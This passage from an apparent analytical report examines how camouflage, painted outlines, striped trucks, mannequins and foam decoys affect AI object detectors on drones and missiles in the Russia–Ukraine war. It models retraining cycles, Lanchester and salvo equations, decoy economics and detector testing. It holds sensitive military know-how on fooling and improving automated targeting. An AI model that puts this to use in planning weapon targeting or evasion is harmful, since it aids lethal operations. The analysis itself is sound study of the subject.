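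Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, supported that explanation in September 2024. Discussing AI models and their data, she said that with tyres on the wings, "a lot of computer vision models have difficulty identifying that that's a plane". Her remark is good evidence that people in the American military knew of models that had trouble with such pictures. Newdick treats it as confirmation, but Moore didn't say which models had trouble or how often they failed, and she didn't mention any missile that had missed a bomber because of tyres.

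Her remark also covers only one of the two kinds of software that tyres might affect. Rows of tyres can hide some of the features that a trained detector relies on. They also worsen the match for a missile that compares its camera view with a stored picture of bare wings, though the aircraft's outline stays the same. The missile's owner might be able to fix this by loading a newer satellite photograph that shows the tyres, which is much less work than retraining a detector.

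Russia has also tried to give its enemy false targets. RFE/RL, the US-funded broadcaster, reported in June 2026 that Russia had painted the outlines of aircraft and submarines at its bases to lure missiles onto empty concrete. One outline, of a Tu-95MS, appeared in satellite images from 2023, according to Actualno, a Bulgarian news site relaying the British newspaper The Telegraph. Such an outline might fool a missile that dives steeply and has only a daylight camera, but this one was recognized as paint in the satellite images. Neither RFE/RL nor Actualno describes a missile hitting a painted outline. In the same period, Russia painted dark and light shading on its warships in Crimea to break up their outlines, again with no published measure of the effect.

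The clearer claims of success in this war concern decoys meant to fool people. The steel company Metinvest said in August 2023 that it had delivered 250 replica guns and radars to Ukraine's forces. Mykola Oleshchuk, then commander of the Ukrainian air force, said that Russian missiles had hit dummy Patriot batteries and dummy aircraft, Reuters reported in July 2024. Berliner Zeitung's *Russische Truppen sollen KI-Drohnen mit Puppen in Uniform täuschen* relays both statements. Oleshchuk had an interest in making this claim, but when a missile hits a dummy, the dummy's owner can film the evidence. It is harder to prove that tyres laid on a bomber protected it, because if a missile misses, nobody on the ground can tell whether the tyres, jamming or a poor launch was responsible.

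### Striped trucks

In late May 2026, Russian bloggers began reporting military trucks with bold black-and-white stripes. One posted a photograph of a striped Kamaz on 31 May and described the paint as an attempt to confuse the guidance of enemy drones, according to Modern Ghana's *Why Russian trucks in Ukraine are covered in ‘zebra’ camouflage* (2026), a copy of a France 24 report. The paint covered nearly the whole truck, including the wheels and tyres. It came in two designs, one with roughly straight stripes and the other with swirls like leaves.

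The paint appeared during a Ukrainian campaign against supply traffic far behind the front, on roads that civilians also use. Strikes on this traffic had quadrupled between February and May. Tochnyi, a group that checks war footage against maps, located 130 strikes on Russian supply vehicles in May, according to Vesti.bg's *Тактика от 100 години*, citing The Telegraph. One of the main weapons was the Hornet, whose developers trained its software on thousands of hours of video of Russian equipment.

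Forest-green paint and the "Z" that Russia puts on its vehicles would be obvious clues to a detector that a truck is military. Geert De Cubber, who studies autonomous systems at Belgium's military academy, told RFE/RL that stripes would certainly affect a detector's performance if its training pictures contained no striped trucks. This is a sound reason to expect some effect, but we can't infer the size of the effect from it.

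No one seems to have published a test of any detector on pictures of these trucks. The closest substitute is a camouflage experiment by Stein and colleagues, which didn't include striped paint. Their detector was better at finding vehicles under multi-spectral covers than under branches or nets. The group attributes this to the covers changing a vehicle's surface but leaving most of its edges and shape visible. Paint also leaves the shape visible, so it might have a similarly modest effect, unless high-contrast stripes create false edges that the covers don't.

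Distance also affects whether a camera can make out the stripes. If they are 25 centimetres wide, which is a guess, the basic 640-pixel camera blends them into grey until the drone is within about 140 metres. A 1,920-pixel camera could distinguish them at about 415 metres, which is inside the Hornet's lock-on range. So a higher-resolution camera, which normally helps a detector, could expose it to the stripes earlier.

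Newdick points out that the striped patterns may not work against infrared sensors, especially those that use longer wavelengths. White and dark paint give off similar amounts of heat at the same temperature. Dark stripes warm up more in the sun, so a thermal camera might show faint stripes on a bright afternoon, but the engine and exhaust would still stand out. *Why Russian trucks in Ukraine are covered in ‘zebra’ camouflage* (2026), from the British defence institute RUSI, adds that the result depends on how the weapon combines its daylight and thermal cameras, and on whether the paint reduces the heat the truck gives off.

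Ukrainian analysts at Defense Express, quoted by Vesti.bg, expect the paint to have little effect once a human operator has a truck in their sights, and think an operator with a thermal camera may not even notice it. Newdick suggests that the paint is meant for the earlier stage, when software searches for trucks by itself. If the software doesn't draw a box around a truck, an operator watching several drones may never look at it. The paint would then be useful even if a human made every final decision, but nobody has reported how often this happens.

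The two armies' statements don't establish whether the paint works. Major Mykola Kolesnyk, who commands a Ukrainian drone regiment, said on 3 June that it would not hinder his crews in any way, according to UNITED24 Media's *Russia’s “Zebra” Vehicles Are Still Easy Prey for Ukrainian Drones, Commander Says* (2026). He gave no figures, and he spoke only days after the first photographs appeared, so he can't have had many striped trucks to judge from. The Russian bloggers explained the paint's purpose but reported no results. Even a count of burnt-out striped trucks would mean little unless we knew how many striped and plain trucks had used the same roads.

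### Dummies beside the road

In November 2026, the Ukrainian Telegram channel Exilenova+ posted a 12-second video of what it said were fake Russian firing positions. UNN's *Russians have begun placing soldier mannequins in the temporarily occupied territories* describes pickup trucks with mannequins in uniforms and helmets next to mock machine guns. The trucks imitate the mobile teams that Russia uses to shoot down drones along its supply roads. The channel also said mannequins were in small shelters and dugouts beside the roads.

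The idea that these dummies are meant to fool AI comes from the channel, according to Berliner Zeitung. UNN, citing The Moscow Times, says there is no reliable data on whether they work. Both armies also used mannequins before drones with object detectors were common. In October 2024, videos showed Russian dummies in a wood, one apparently holding a rocket launcher. The Telegraph's experts thought the dummies were bait for human pilots of FPV drones. A source in Ukraine's special forces told the newspaper that Russian troops had increasingly used fake soldiers near Kherson since 2022.

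The old pickup probably matters more than the mannequins for fooling a detector. At 300 metres, the basic camera shows a standing person as about one pixel wide and three tall, while a five-metre pickup seen from the side is about nine pixels long. At 100 metres, the person is still only about three pixels by ten. So a drone searching for vehicles would presumably find the pickup with or without mannequins in it. The uniforms and mock guns could still persuade an operator who looks at the image before approving the attack.

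Mannequins and stripes also fail in different ways. If the stripes don't work, the truck is about as easy to find as it was before, or easier. If the drones ignore a mannequin, the Russians have wasted the effort of setting up an old pickup but are no less protected than before. It is also harder to retrain a detector to ignore mannequins than to recognize striped trucks. A developer can add striped trucks to the "truck" class, but a pickup with a dummy gunner is still a real pickup, and at a distance little distinguishes the dummy from a person except its lack of movement and body heat.

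### Paint, retrain, repaint

Todd Humphreys expects any particular paint scheme to work only briefly. He described the contest to RFE/RL as a cycle in which developers retrain a detector on thousands of images of painted vehicles, but the other side can then change the paint, and the developers have to start again.

A simple model shows what such a cycle is worth. Suppose the painters introduce a new pattern every P weeks, and a retrained detector reaches the drones R weeks after each pattern first appears. The pattern then protects the trucks for the first R weeks out of every P:

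share of time protected = R / P (or 100% if R is larger than P)

With retraining in 2 weeks and a new pattern every 6, the paint protects for a third of the time.

| Time to retrain and update (R) | New pattern every 3 weeks | New pattern every 6 weeks | New pattern every 12 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 week | 33% | 17% | 8% |
| 2 weeks | 67% | 33% | 17% |
| 4 weeks | 100% | 67% | 33% |

If the developers halve R, the painters have to work twice as fast to keep the same protection.

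In the model, each new pattern hides a truck completely and retraining fully restores detection. Neither is likely. Suppose a detector flags 80% of plain trucks, 40% of trucks in a new pattern, and 80% again after retraining. With R at 2 and P at 6, it flags (1/3 × 40%) + (2/3 × 80%), or about 67% of trucks on average. Repainting then reduces the number of trucks the drones find by a sixth, compared with a third under the model's original assumptions.

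The Russians may gain even less from the stripes. Newdick notes that a developer could train drones to look for them, since nothing else on the battlefield looks like them and any striped vehicle must be hostile. If the retrained detector finds 95% of striped trucks, the average detection rate rises to about 77%, which is hardly better for the Russians than leaving the trucks green. The stripes also make a truck more conspicuous to people.

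Another assumption is that every truck is repainted on the same day. If the army takes two weeks to repaint its trucks at a steady rate, and the enemy starts collecting pictures on the first day, the average truck gets one week of protection in every six. If repainting takes four weeks, the average drops to half a week, and half of the trucks get a pattern that the drones already recognise.

The model also assumes that the detector still recognises old patterns after it learns a new one. Otherwise, the painters could go back to last month's stripes. The results from Stein and colleagues give some reason to doubt this assumption. The mix of training pictures that worked best for multi-spectral covers scored 79.8% on them but only 62.9% on foliage, where a different mix scored 74.2%. Developers can keep the old pictures in the training set, but a small network on a cheap drone may struggle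 to learn every pattern equally well.

Finally, the model leaves out operators and thermal cameras. If a thermal camera can detect the target despite the paint from the first day, the paint gives almost no protection, whatever P and R are.

No one has published a value for either delay. The two designs on the trucks are more likely the work of different units than a response to retraining. RFE/RL suggested that the patterns might already be evolving, but Newdick's article of 1 June shows both designs only a day after the photograph of the striped Kamaz, and retraining could hardly have prompted the second that quickly. Using several patterns at once would still be a reasonable tactic, because the developers would need pictures of all of them.

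The Economist covered the contest in July 2026, and Infobae's *Cómo esconderse de los drones asesinos* (2026) carries its report in Spanish. The magazine expects any one pattern to work only temporarily, because striped trucks will appear in training data once they are common. A spokesman for Brave1, the Ukrainian government's defence technology programme, told the magazine that the Russians were adapting but that Ukraine was adapting faster. In the model's terms, he was claiming that R is smaller than P. He had declined to give RFE/RL any specifics, so the claim can't be checked. The magazine also reports that some Russian drones now have dazzle paint, presumably against Ukrainian interceptors, so Ukraine may have to retrain two sets of detectors.

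### What makes each delay longer or shorter

Retraining a detector to recognise the striped trucks starts with pictures of them, and Russian bloggers supplied some of the first by posting photographs on Telegram. These are useful, but they mostly show a truck from the ground and close by, while a drone has to recognise it from above and at a distance. Footage from reconnaissance and attack drones is a better match, but someone has to find the trucks in it by eye because the existing detector may have missed them.

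Developers may not need thousands of real photographs, as Humphreys suggests. Stein and colleagues raised their detector's score on foliage by 20 points by training it on edited pictures, with no real pictures of camouflaged vehicles. To improve poor results with multi-spectral covers, they trained the editing model on 14 pairs of pictures. A detector trained on the resulting images scored 4.4 points higher on those covers than one trained without any camouflage. A developer could probably collect 14 pictures of striped trucks in a day, but the method still needs testing on small trucks seen from the air.

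With the same tools, a developer could train on stripes, swirls and checks before the enemy uses them. This would bring R close to zero for any pattern similar to those. The limits of this approach are uncertain. Newdick asks how hard it would be to overcome an endless supply of patterns, and cites Moore's concern that programmers could spend huge amounts of time on computer vision and gain very little once a new pattern appeared.

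Green paint and a painted "Z" help to separate an army truck from a civilian one of the same make. A detector trained to recognise a truck in any colours loses some of that information, so it may find more military trucks but also flag more civilian ones. De Cubber warns that a detector trained on military buses should not extend the label to school buses. Testing for this takes time, and a developer who skips the tests can shorten R but will lower precision.

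The new software then has to reach the drones before launch, because a Hornet flies only once. This may take only hours if launch crews can load a new detector from a laptop, but if only the factory can do it, the drones already in storage keep the old one. Janes's source gave a rate of about 110 launches a day, at which a stock of 1,500 Hornets would last about two weeks. Ukraine also says it uses more than 70 systems with AI and computer vision, so one new pattern could require separate updates for many detectors.

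On the Russian side, P depends on paint, labour and the time that trucks can spend off the road. White paint is cheap, but a crew has to cover nearly the whole outside of each truck, which can't carry ammunition while it dries. The painters also need to know when a pattern has stopped working. Rising losses are a poor signal, because they could also mean that Ukraine is launching more drones. Captured drones with readable software would be a much better guide, because the Russians could check each newer one to see whether the Ukrainians had adapted to the pattern.

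Better autonomy could slow the retraining. When a Hornet's operator sees a striped truck on the screen with no detection box around it, the developers can learn about the new pattern that day. A drone without a link sends back no record of missing the truck, so its developers would have to find out about the new paint from other drones or from Telegram.

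## How much is better perception worth against greater numbers and cheap decoys?

An army whose drones keep hitting decoys can improve the detector or send more drones. To choose, it needs to know how many extra drones a better detector is worth. The best-known method for comparing quality with numbers dates from the First World War, when the British engineer Frederick Lanchester wrote two equations for forces that shoot at each other from a distance.

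### Why numbers count twice

Suppose J German jets fight M American Mustangs, a propeller-driven fighter. Each jet shoots down j Mustangs a minute, and each Mustang shoots down m jets a minute. Then:

Mustangs lost per minute = j × J

jets lost per minute = m × M

Dividing the first equation by the second gives the number of Mustangs lost for each jet lost, which is (j × J) / (m × M). Multiplying out, m × M × (Mustangs lost) equals j × J × (jets lost) at every moment. The next step, which Niall MacKay explains in a University of Oxford lecture on air combat, is to add up these small losses over the whole battle. Adding up M times each small change in M gives half the change in M², and the same goes for J, so:

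m × M² − j × J² = a constant

Each side's fighting strength is therefore its lethality times the square of its numbers. The stronger side wins, and the constant determines how many of its aircraft are left. If each jet is nine times as lethal as a Mustang, the two sides are equal when M² = 9 × J², or three Mustangs for each jet.

For example, suppose 100 jets fight 300 Mustangs, and each Mustang shoots down 0.01 jets a minute while each jet shoots down 0.09 Mustangs. In the first minute, the Mustangs shoot down 3 jets and the jets shoot down 9 Mustangs. Both sides lose 3% of their force, so the ratio stays at three to one, and they continue to shrink at the same percentage rate until no aircraft are left. Numbers count twice because the larger side fires more shots and also has more aircraft to lose.

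### Jets, Mustangs and swarms

American analysts recently used the jets and Mustangs as an example for thinking about drones. *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare* (Burdette et al., 2026), a report from the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, includes quantity against quality among its four contests. According to ScienceBlog's *The Next War Will Be Won by Whoever Has the Most Expendable*, the report puts the lethality advantage of the Me 262, the first operational jet fighter, over the P-51D Mustang at roughly nine to one, and finds that three times as many Mustangs would have been enough to cancel it. The analysts also suspect that nine to one is about as large an advantage as anyone can get over a capable enemy.

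ScienceBlog gives a modern version in which 950 cheap drones beat 300 autonomous jets that are nine times as lethal. The result follows from the equation, but the margin is small. The jets' strength is 9 × 300², or 810,000, and the drones' is 950², or 902,500. The drones win with about 304 left, having lost 646. The jets would win if they were 10.1 times as lethal.

The argument for mass then depends on price. The RAND analysts estimate that a crewed Chinese J-20 would cost 4.7 times as much as a robotic fighter roughly like the experimental XQ-58 Valkyrie. At that price, three robotic fighters for every J-20 would cost 64% as much as the J-20s. In the past, the side that relied on numbers usually had to spend more in total, and the analysts think AI could change this.

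Chinese officers have drawn the same lesson. McCauley (2026), in *Achieving Victory Through Quantity*, summarises an article from the 17 March 2026 issue of PLA Daily, the newspaper of China's armed forces. The article cites the square law to argue that swarms of cheap drones could win through quantity and partly replace the pursuit of a few very capable weapons. It adds that a country has to control costs, mass-produce the drones and keep supplying them to the units that use them, and that people still have to plan and deal with surprises. The article mentions neither Ukraine nor Iran, though McCauley thinks both wars influenced it.

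The PLA Daily article also assumes that the drones are linked and intelligent enough to take advantage of their numbers. The square law requires this because it assumes that every unit always has a live enemy in view and switches to another as soon as it destroys one. Drones that can't communicate may all attack the same vehicle.

### What the records of air combat show

In *Concentration and Asymmetry in Air Combat*, Horwood, MacKay and Price looked for the square law in records of air battles and didn't find it. If the law held, the ratio of the two sides' losses would vary in proportion to the ratio of their numbers. In the Battle of Britain, the ratio of numbers explained less than 5% of the day-to-day variation in the ratio of losses. The air war between the United States and Japan gave similar results.

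They also estimated the power to which each side's numbers should be raised. This exponent is 2 under Lanchester's square law and 1 under his linear law, where doubling the numbers only doubles the strength. They found 1.3 for the Luftwaffe and 0.8 for the Royal Air Force in 1940, and 1.3 for the Americans and 0.9 for the Japanese in the Pacific. The results were close to linear, but massing aircraft helped the attackers somewhat and didn't help the defenders at all.

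The exponent decides whether the RAND argument about price works. With an exponent of n on both sides, a ninefold advantage in lethality offsets a disadvantage in numbers of 9 to the power 1/n:

| Exponent | Numbers that offset ninefold lethality | Cost of those numbers, if each unit costs 4.7 times less | Numbers that offset 2.25-fold lethality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (square law) | 3.0 | 64% | 1.5 |
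| 1.3 | 5.4 | 115% | 1.9 |
| 1 (linear law) | 9.0 | 191% | 2.25 |

The large force is the cheaper choice against a ninefold advantage only if its exponent is above about 1.4, which is higher than any that Horwood and colleagues found. They warn, however, that their figures for 1940 combine all of a day's fights, which hides part of the difference between the two sides, so the attackers' true exponent may be higher. If the enemy is only four times as lethal, robotic fighters at that price are the better buy even under the linear law.

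The Me 262 itself is a poor test. On 10 April 1945, American bombers and their escorts shot down 30 of 50 Me 262s and lost 10 bombers to them, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *April 10, 1945*. Under the square law, jets with a ninefold advantage would lose three aircraft for each one they shot down only if they were outnumbered 27 to 1. For 50 jets, that would require about 1,350 American aircraft, all shooting at the jets and within their reach. Horwood and colleagues also caution against reading the Allied victory as proof that massed fighters win air battles, because by then Germany was fighting on several fronts and couldn't find enough pilots and fuel for the aircraft its factories were delivering.

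These records all concern crewed aircraft, mostly from the 1940s, and a swarm that shares everything its members see might follow the square law more closely. The most likely reason the law fails is that a side can't target aircraft it hasn't noticed, however many aircraft it has. Horwood and colleagues write that one side gains a lopsided advantage when it can hide all or part of its force from the other's weapons.

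### Guns that fire again and drones that fly once

A better detector increases lethality by directing a larger share of fire at real targets. With the earlier figures of 10 vehicles and 30 decoys, one third of the strikes guided by detector A land on vehicles, compared with three quarters for detector B. If the weapons are otherwise identical, the side with B destroys real targets 2.25 times as fast as the side with A.

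Suppose two forces of ground robots with machine guns shoot at each other, and the survivors keep shooting. One force uses detector A, the other uses detector B, and each hides among three decoys per robot. If all the robots can see each other's positions, the square law applies, and B's 2.25-fold advantage makes up for being outnumbered by √2.25, or 1.5, to 1. A hundred robots with detector B are an even match for 150 with detector A. Against 120, they would win with 60 left.

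For most of the drones in Ukraine, this is the wrong calculation. An FPV drone, a Hornet or a Molniya is gone after one attack, whether it hits a tank or a shed, so it has no later shots to lose by being destroyed first. The number of targets destroyed is simply:

targets destroyed = drones launched × share aimed at real targets × chance that an attack succeeds

If 300 single-use drones with detector B attack and 40% of attacks succeed, they destroy 90 vehicles. With detector A they destroy 40, and the army would need 675 drones to destroy 90. Detector B is therefore worth as much as having 2.25 times as many drones. It is worth less to an army whose robots fight under the square law, because that army could make up for using detector A with 1.5 times as many robots.

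The square law can still apply to the crews that launch the drones. The Ukrainian attack at Borysivka, for example, was aimed at a Russian drone crew. When crews hunt each other, a crew that survives can launch again, so the side that destroys crews faster also faces fewer launches. If both sides knew where all the enemy's crews were, B would offset a 1.5-to-1 disadvantage in crews, although a crew using A would still need 2.25 times as many drones to do the same damage. But crews hide, and a searching drone finds more of them when there are more to find. Each side's losses are then proportional to the product of the two sides' numbers. Dividing one side's loss equation by the other's cancels those numbers and leaves the linear law, under which B is again worth 2.25 to 1.

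*Modeling the Lethality of Small Attack Drones and Loitering Munitions* (2026) examines a similar choice between quality and quantity but includes price, comparing an FPV quadcopter at about $1,200 with a high-end loitering munition at about $41,000. The model multiplies the weapon's chances of success at each stage of an attack, such as surviving countermeasures, hitting the vehicle and setting off the warhead properly. Improving any one of these chances by a factor of 2.25 therefore improves the overall chance of success by the same factor, provided the others don't change.

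Against an opponent with jammers and protected vehicles, a quadcopter in the model has a 19% chance of disabling an armoured vehicle, and a loitering munition has a 47% chance. The loitering munition is therefore about 2.5 times as likely to do so, at 34 times the price. With the lower chances used to plan for a bad campaign, 14% and 44%, disabling 450 vehicles would take about 3,200 quadcopters, costing $3.76 million, or about 1,020 loitering munitions, costing $41.9 million.

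The inputs are estimates from interviews, footage and other open sources. They may overstate the quadcopter's effectiveness, because the same article reports Ukrainian special forces' figures of 10 to 15 FPV drones needed for one heavily modified vehicle. At that rate, 450 vehicles would take 4,500 to 6,750 quadcopters. They would still cost at most $8.1 million, but someone has to carry them to the front and fly them, usually with one pilot per drone. A small force on a remote island might therefore prefer 1,020 expensive weapons, which the article suggests is partly why the US Marine Corps chose them.

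A better detector, though, doesn't have to raise the price nearly 34 times. Suppose a single-use drone costs $6,000 with detector A. If every drone hits what it attacks, it takes three drones on average to hit a real vehicle, at a cost of $18,000. With detector B it takes 1.33, so the army could spend up to $13,500 per drone, or $7,500 more, before detector B became the more expensive choice. The Jetson computers in captured Russian drones cost a few hundred dollars, and once developers have trained a detector, copying it costs almost nothing.

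### Volleys, defences and surviving decoys

Lanchester pictured a steady stream of fire. Davis (2025), in *Drones and the Changing Character of War*, argues that drones behave more like missiles, which arrive in volleys, steer themselves and can be intercepted on the way. The American naval officer Wayne Hughes built a model for this kind of fighting, which he set out in *A salvo model of warships in missile combat* (1995). A version in the U.S. Naval Institute's *Punching Combat's Equations* (1991) also gives each side a scouting effectiveness between 0 and 1, for how well it finds its targets. In simplified form:

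targets lost = (scouting × weapons fired − weapons stopped) / hits needed per target

If the share of strikes on real vehicles replaces scouting, the model shows how defences can magnify a difference between detectors. Suppose 30 drones attack 10 vehicles whose guns and jammers can stop 10 drones, and one hit destroys a vehicle. With detector A, 10 drones head for vehicles and the defenders stop them all. With detector B, an average of 22.5 drones head for vehicles, and the 12.5 that get through are enough to destroy all 10.

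The army with A could get the same result by sending 67.5 drones, so B is still worth 2.25 times as many weapons. But an army that can't send that many gets nothing from detector A. The difference is this large only if the defenders ignore drones diving on decoys. If they stop drones at random, about seven of A's drones and 15 of B's reach vehicles.

The Naval Institute article also points out that a fleet that loses half its ships loses half the guns and missiles they use to protect one another, but chaff (clouds of metal strips that confuse radar) doesn't weaken as ships sink. Decoys on land are similar if they survive the attacks or soldiers replace them quickly. Once only 5 of the 10 vehicles remain among 30 decoys, B puts 60% of its strikes on vehicles and A only 20%, so B's advantage grows from 2.25 to 3. If attacks use up decoys as fast as vehicles, the advantage stays at 2.25.

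### Seeing first

Davis sums up Hughes's advice to navies as "fire effectively first". Davis's example on land is an American M1A2 tank driving towards a drone operator, who can attack it with six drones, one after another, before the tank gets close enough to shoot back. Whether six attacks are decisive depends on how often each one succeeds. If one in five disables a tank, six have a 74% chance of doing so. If disabling a tank takes 10 to 15 drones on average, as it does for the heavily modified Russian vehicles, the chance is only 34 to 47%.

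In a duel between two drones that carry guns, seeing the other one first gives the first shot. Suppose they then take turns, and each shot has the same chance p of destroying its target. The first to shoot wins at once with probability p. Otherwise both have to miss for the duel to start again, which happens with probability (1 − p)². Its overall chance of winning is therefore:

p / (1 − (1 − p)²) = 1 / (2 − p)

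The first drone to shoot wins 56% of duels when weapons hit 20% of the time, and 91% when they hit 90% of the time. Better perception helps a drone shoot first, so it is worth more when the drone's weapon is accurate.

Seeing the enemy much earlier can allow several unanswered shots. With a weapon that hits 30% of the time, the first to shoot wins 59% of duels, but three unanswered shots before the exchange begins raise that to 86%. But drones are small, so they see each other late. A drone one metre wide spans 15 pixels on a basic 640-pixel camera at 37 metres, and on a camera three times as sharp at 111 metres. If two drones fly towards each other at 30 metres per second each, the sharper camera gives a lead of 1.2 seconds. If one approaches from behind and closes at 10 metres per second, the lead is over seven seconds, and the drone in front may not have a camera pointing backwards.

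Human pilots have lost fights like this. Horwood and colleagues report that in the 1982 Falklands War, British Harriers often shot down low-flying Argentine aircraft whose pilots were absorbed in their attack and saw nothing until the Harriers had fired their missiles. Nobody seems to have published measurements of duels between drones, so the percentages above come only from arithmetic.

An interceptor that rams its target is lost even when it succeeds, so the result depends on whether the target detects it in time to turn away. A reconnaissance drone that detects an interceptor two seconds before impact may escape and go on watching the front for weeks. Its side probably gains more from that continued reconnaissance than from the enemy's wasted interceptor.

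### What a decoy may cost

A decoy pays for itself in munitions when it costs less than the munitions it can be expected to draw:

highest worthwhile price = decoy acceptance rate × price of the munition

Suppose the enemy uses $6,000 drones and attacks each decoy at most once. A decoy is then worth up to $3,600 against detector A, which accepts 60% of decoys as targets, and up to $600 against detector B, which accepts 10%. A $2,000 decoy would therefore make a profit against A and a loss against B. If the enemy retrains its detector after the defender has ordered the decoys, they could become unprofitable within weeks.

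A wooden decoy that soldiers can repair in an hour may also draw several attacks, and each one adds to what the decoy is worth. A decoy is also more likely to be attacked when more drones fly past it. If five drones each had an independent 10% chance of attacking a decoy, the chance that at least one would attack would be 41%, and the decoy would be worth about $2,460. But drones with the same software will often classify the same object the same way, so the real figure would be lower.

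The rule also assumes that the enemy has enough drones to attack everything its detector flags. With detector A, that means 27 drones for 9 flagged vehicles and 18 flagged decoys. If the enemy has only 9 drones, on average 6 hit decoys and 3 hit vehicles. The 30 decoys have then drawn $36,000 in munitions, or $1,200 each, which is a third of the price the rule allows. But they have also saved six vehicles, which adds $10,000 per decoy if a vehicle is worth $50,000. Decoys are therefore most valuable to a defender whose vehicles are expensive and whose enemy is short of drones, since an enemy with plenty will eventually attack the vehicles too.

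### Foam drones and cheap interceptors

The same arithmetic applies in the air, where the decoys fly towards the defender. Since 2024, Russia has sent unarmed drones along with its armed Shaheds and Gerans. Maurin describes two types, the foam Gerbera and the wooden Parodiya. Both carry a Luneburg lens, a ball that strengthens their radar echo enough for defenders to treat them as armed. He puts the decoys' price below $10,000 and cites media reports that they made up half of the drones in these attacks.

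Western surface-to-air interceptors cost between several hundred thousand and several million dollars each. Firing a $1 million interceptor at a Russian decoy that cost at most $10,000 means spending at least $100 for every dollar Russia spent. Even if the defender recognised and ignored 99% of $10,000 decoys, firing $1 million interceptors at the other 1% would cost an average of $10,000 per decoy launched, as much as Russia spent on each one.

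The Sting, a Ukrainian interceptor drone, costs $2,500, according to Maurin. A defender that brings down a $10,000 decoy with one Sting spends a quarter of what the decoy cost. It spends more than the decoy cost only if it needs more than four Stings per decoy, meaning that fewer than one in four succeeds. The $10,000 figure is an upper limit on the decoy's price, so the true break-even point is probably lower. For a $5,000 decoy, it would be two Stings.

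Cheap interceptors also make a good detector less necessary. If 100 drones arrive in one night, half of them decoys, and the defenders fire one interceptor at each, a detector that identified every decoy would save 50 interceptors. That would save $50 million if each interceptor cost $1 million, but only $125,000 with Stings at $2,500 each, so defenders with Stings can shoot at everything.

Defenders can intercept every drone, decoys included, only if they have enough Stings and crews within reach. Suppose 50 armed drones arrive among decoys, and the defenders can make only 60 interceptions. If half of those are spent on decoys, they stop 30 armed drones and 20 get through. A detector that rejected every decoy would let them stop all 50. The detector would then be worth the damage those 20 drones would have done, which could be far more than the price of the Stings.

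Ukraine has also copied the method. Maurin mentions the Spectr, a long-range decoy from the firm OM Defence System, which is meant to exhaust Russian air defences.

### Time, attention and freedom to move

Maurin uses two tests to decide whether a deception is profitable: whether the enemy spends more attacking a decoy than the deceiver spent on it, and whether the deception gives the deceiver more freedom to act. He founded a decoy company, so he has a commercial interest in defining profit broadly. The second test is still reasonable, because some of the best deceptions draw no fire.

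Maurin's fake radio call near Pokrovsk is an example. The Ukrainians were due to occupy a trench the next day but didn't know whether Russian troops had already taken it. Maurin pretended to be calling for help from inside it. Two minutes later, a drone's thermal camera showed two soldiers coming out of a bunker with a third, unarmed person, apparently a prisoner, and searching the trench. The call cost nothing, and the Ukrainians learned that the enemy held the position. Maurin says they later used the same trick to pretend they still held ground while evacuating survivors elsewhere.

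That call fooled people, and Maurin only proposes that the effect extends to automated classifiers. He suggests that even a decoy the enemy rejects may first use up an analyst's attention or a classifier's capacity. The claim about analysts is more convincing, because a rejected decoy hardly slows a drone's detector. A headquarters that compares reports from many sensors could lose more time, because each doubtful object may need a second look from another drone.

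Suppose one operator checks every object the software flags and takes 20 seconds over each. Detector A flags 27 objects among the 10 vehicles and 30 decoys, which takes nine minutes to check. Detector B flags 12, which takes four minutes. In the extra five minutes, a truck driving at 60 km/h covers five kilometres and may be under trees or inside a town before the operator looks at its picture. In that case the decoys have protected the truck without drawing any drones, and measuring their value only by wasted munitions would miss this benefit.

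Air defenders have long known that a fight can go well without many losses on either side. In the Falklands, Horwood and colleagues recount, Argentine pilots often dropped their bombs and fuel tanks early and turned back just because a patrol of two Harriers had been detected. Two decoys that looked like Harriers on radar might also have turned some of them back, at least until the pilots learned to ignore the decoys. An autonomous drone doesn't fear being shot down, so a decoy can turn it back only if someone has programmed the drone to avoid what the decoy imitates.

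## Can an armed force know how good its detectors are before it depends on them?

The calculations in the last section assumed known decoy acceptance rates of 60% for detector A and 10% for detector B. An army has to measure these rates before it can choose between the detectors, and the enemy can introduce new decoys afterwards.

### From stored pictures to a team that plays the enemy

The quickest test uses held-out images, which are labelled pictures that the developer keeps out of the training set. The smallest version of YOLO11 could process 30,000 of them in about 11 minutes on a Jetson computer at 10 watts. If frames from one video end up in both the training and test sets, the detector is tested on tanks it has already seen in front of the same trees, which inflates its score. Splitting the images by place and date avoids most of this overlap.

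Held-out images can test a detector only against decoys that somebody has photographed. A developer with pictures of ten kinds of decoy can still get some idea of how the detector would handle unfamiliar ones by training it on nine kinds, testing it on the tenth, and repeating this with a different kind left out each time.

Simulation can cover more cases, because a programmer can draw a decoy that nobody has built and view it in rain, at dusk or from any height. But the simulated camera may not behave like the real one. Hartnett's team tested patterns that ruined a detector's scores on screen but had no effect when printed and filmed from a drone. A simulator can also err in the other direction, for example by leaving out a decoy's heater and so making the decoy look easier to reject than it is. Building and filming a few of the simulated decoys shows how far to trust the simulator.

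Range trials use the real drone, camera and decoys, and the testers know what every object is. The flights include blur, glare, vibration and the handover from detector to tracker, which are hard to test with stored pictures. But the trials are slow and expensive, so testers may get hundreds of results instead of thousands, often at one site and with decoys they already own. The choice of decoys can decide the result, as in the American missile-defence tests that left out the difficult decoys.

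In an operational trial, ordinary soldiers use the weapon while another team plays the enemy. That team can invent decoys, move them between flights and disguise real vehicles. This is the best peacetime way to find decoys that the developers overlooked, because the team is trying to find them. If the team fools the detector, the army has found a real weakness, but if it fails, the army learns only that this team couldn't do it with the time, money and information it had. A fair trial would give the team a copy of the detector, since an enemy may recover one from a crashed drone.

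The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the Pentagon, has sponsored two programmes on the deception of AI. The first, GARD (Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception), began in 2020 and produced shared tools for attacking and defending networks. One of them is APRICOT, a collection of more than 1,000 photographs of printed adversarial patterns in ordinary public places. The patterns had trouble fooling networks in these uncontrolled settings, but some succeeded, occasionally even against networks they had not been made for. GARD also released simple defences with known weaknesses for researchers to practise breaking.

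GARD mostly tested networks on their own. Its successor, SABER (Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness), is meant to build a team that attacks whole AI-enabled vehicles and aircraft, using physical tricks, electronic warfare and cyberattacks as well as adversarial patterns. DARPA justified the program by saying the Pentagon had no established way to assess such weaknesses in the systems it fields. No success rates from SABER appear to be public, and the Pentagon would probably keep secret any list of what fools its weapons.

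### Three divided by the number of trials

Suppose a detector rejects every decoy in a trial. How high could its true acceptance rate still be? If the true rate is p and the trials are independent, the chance of n rejections in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

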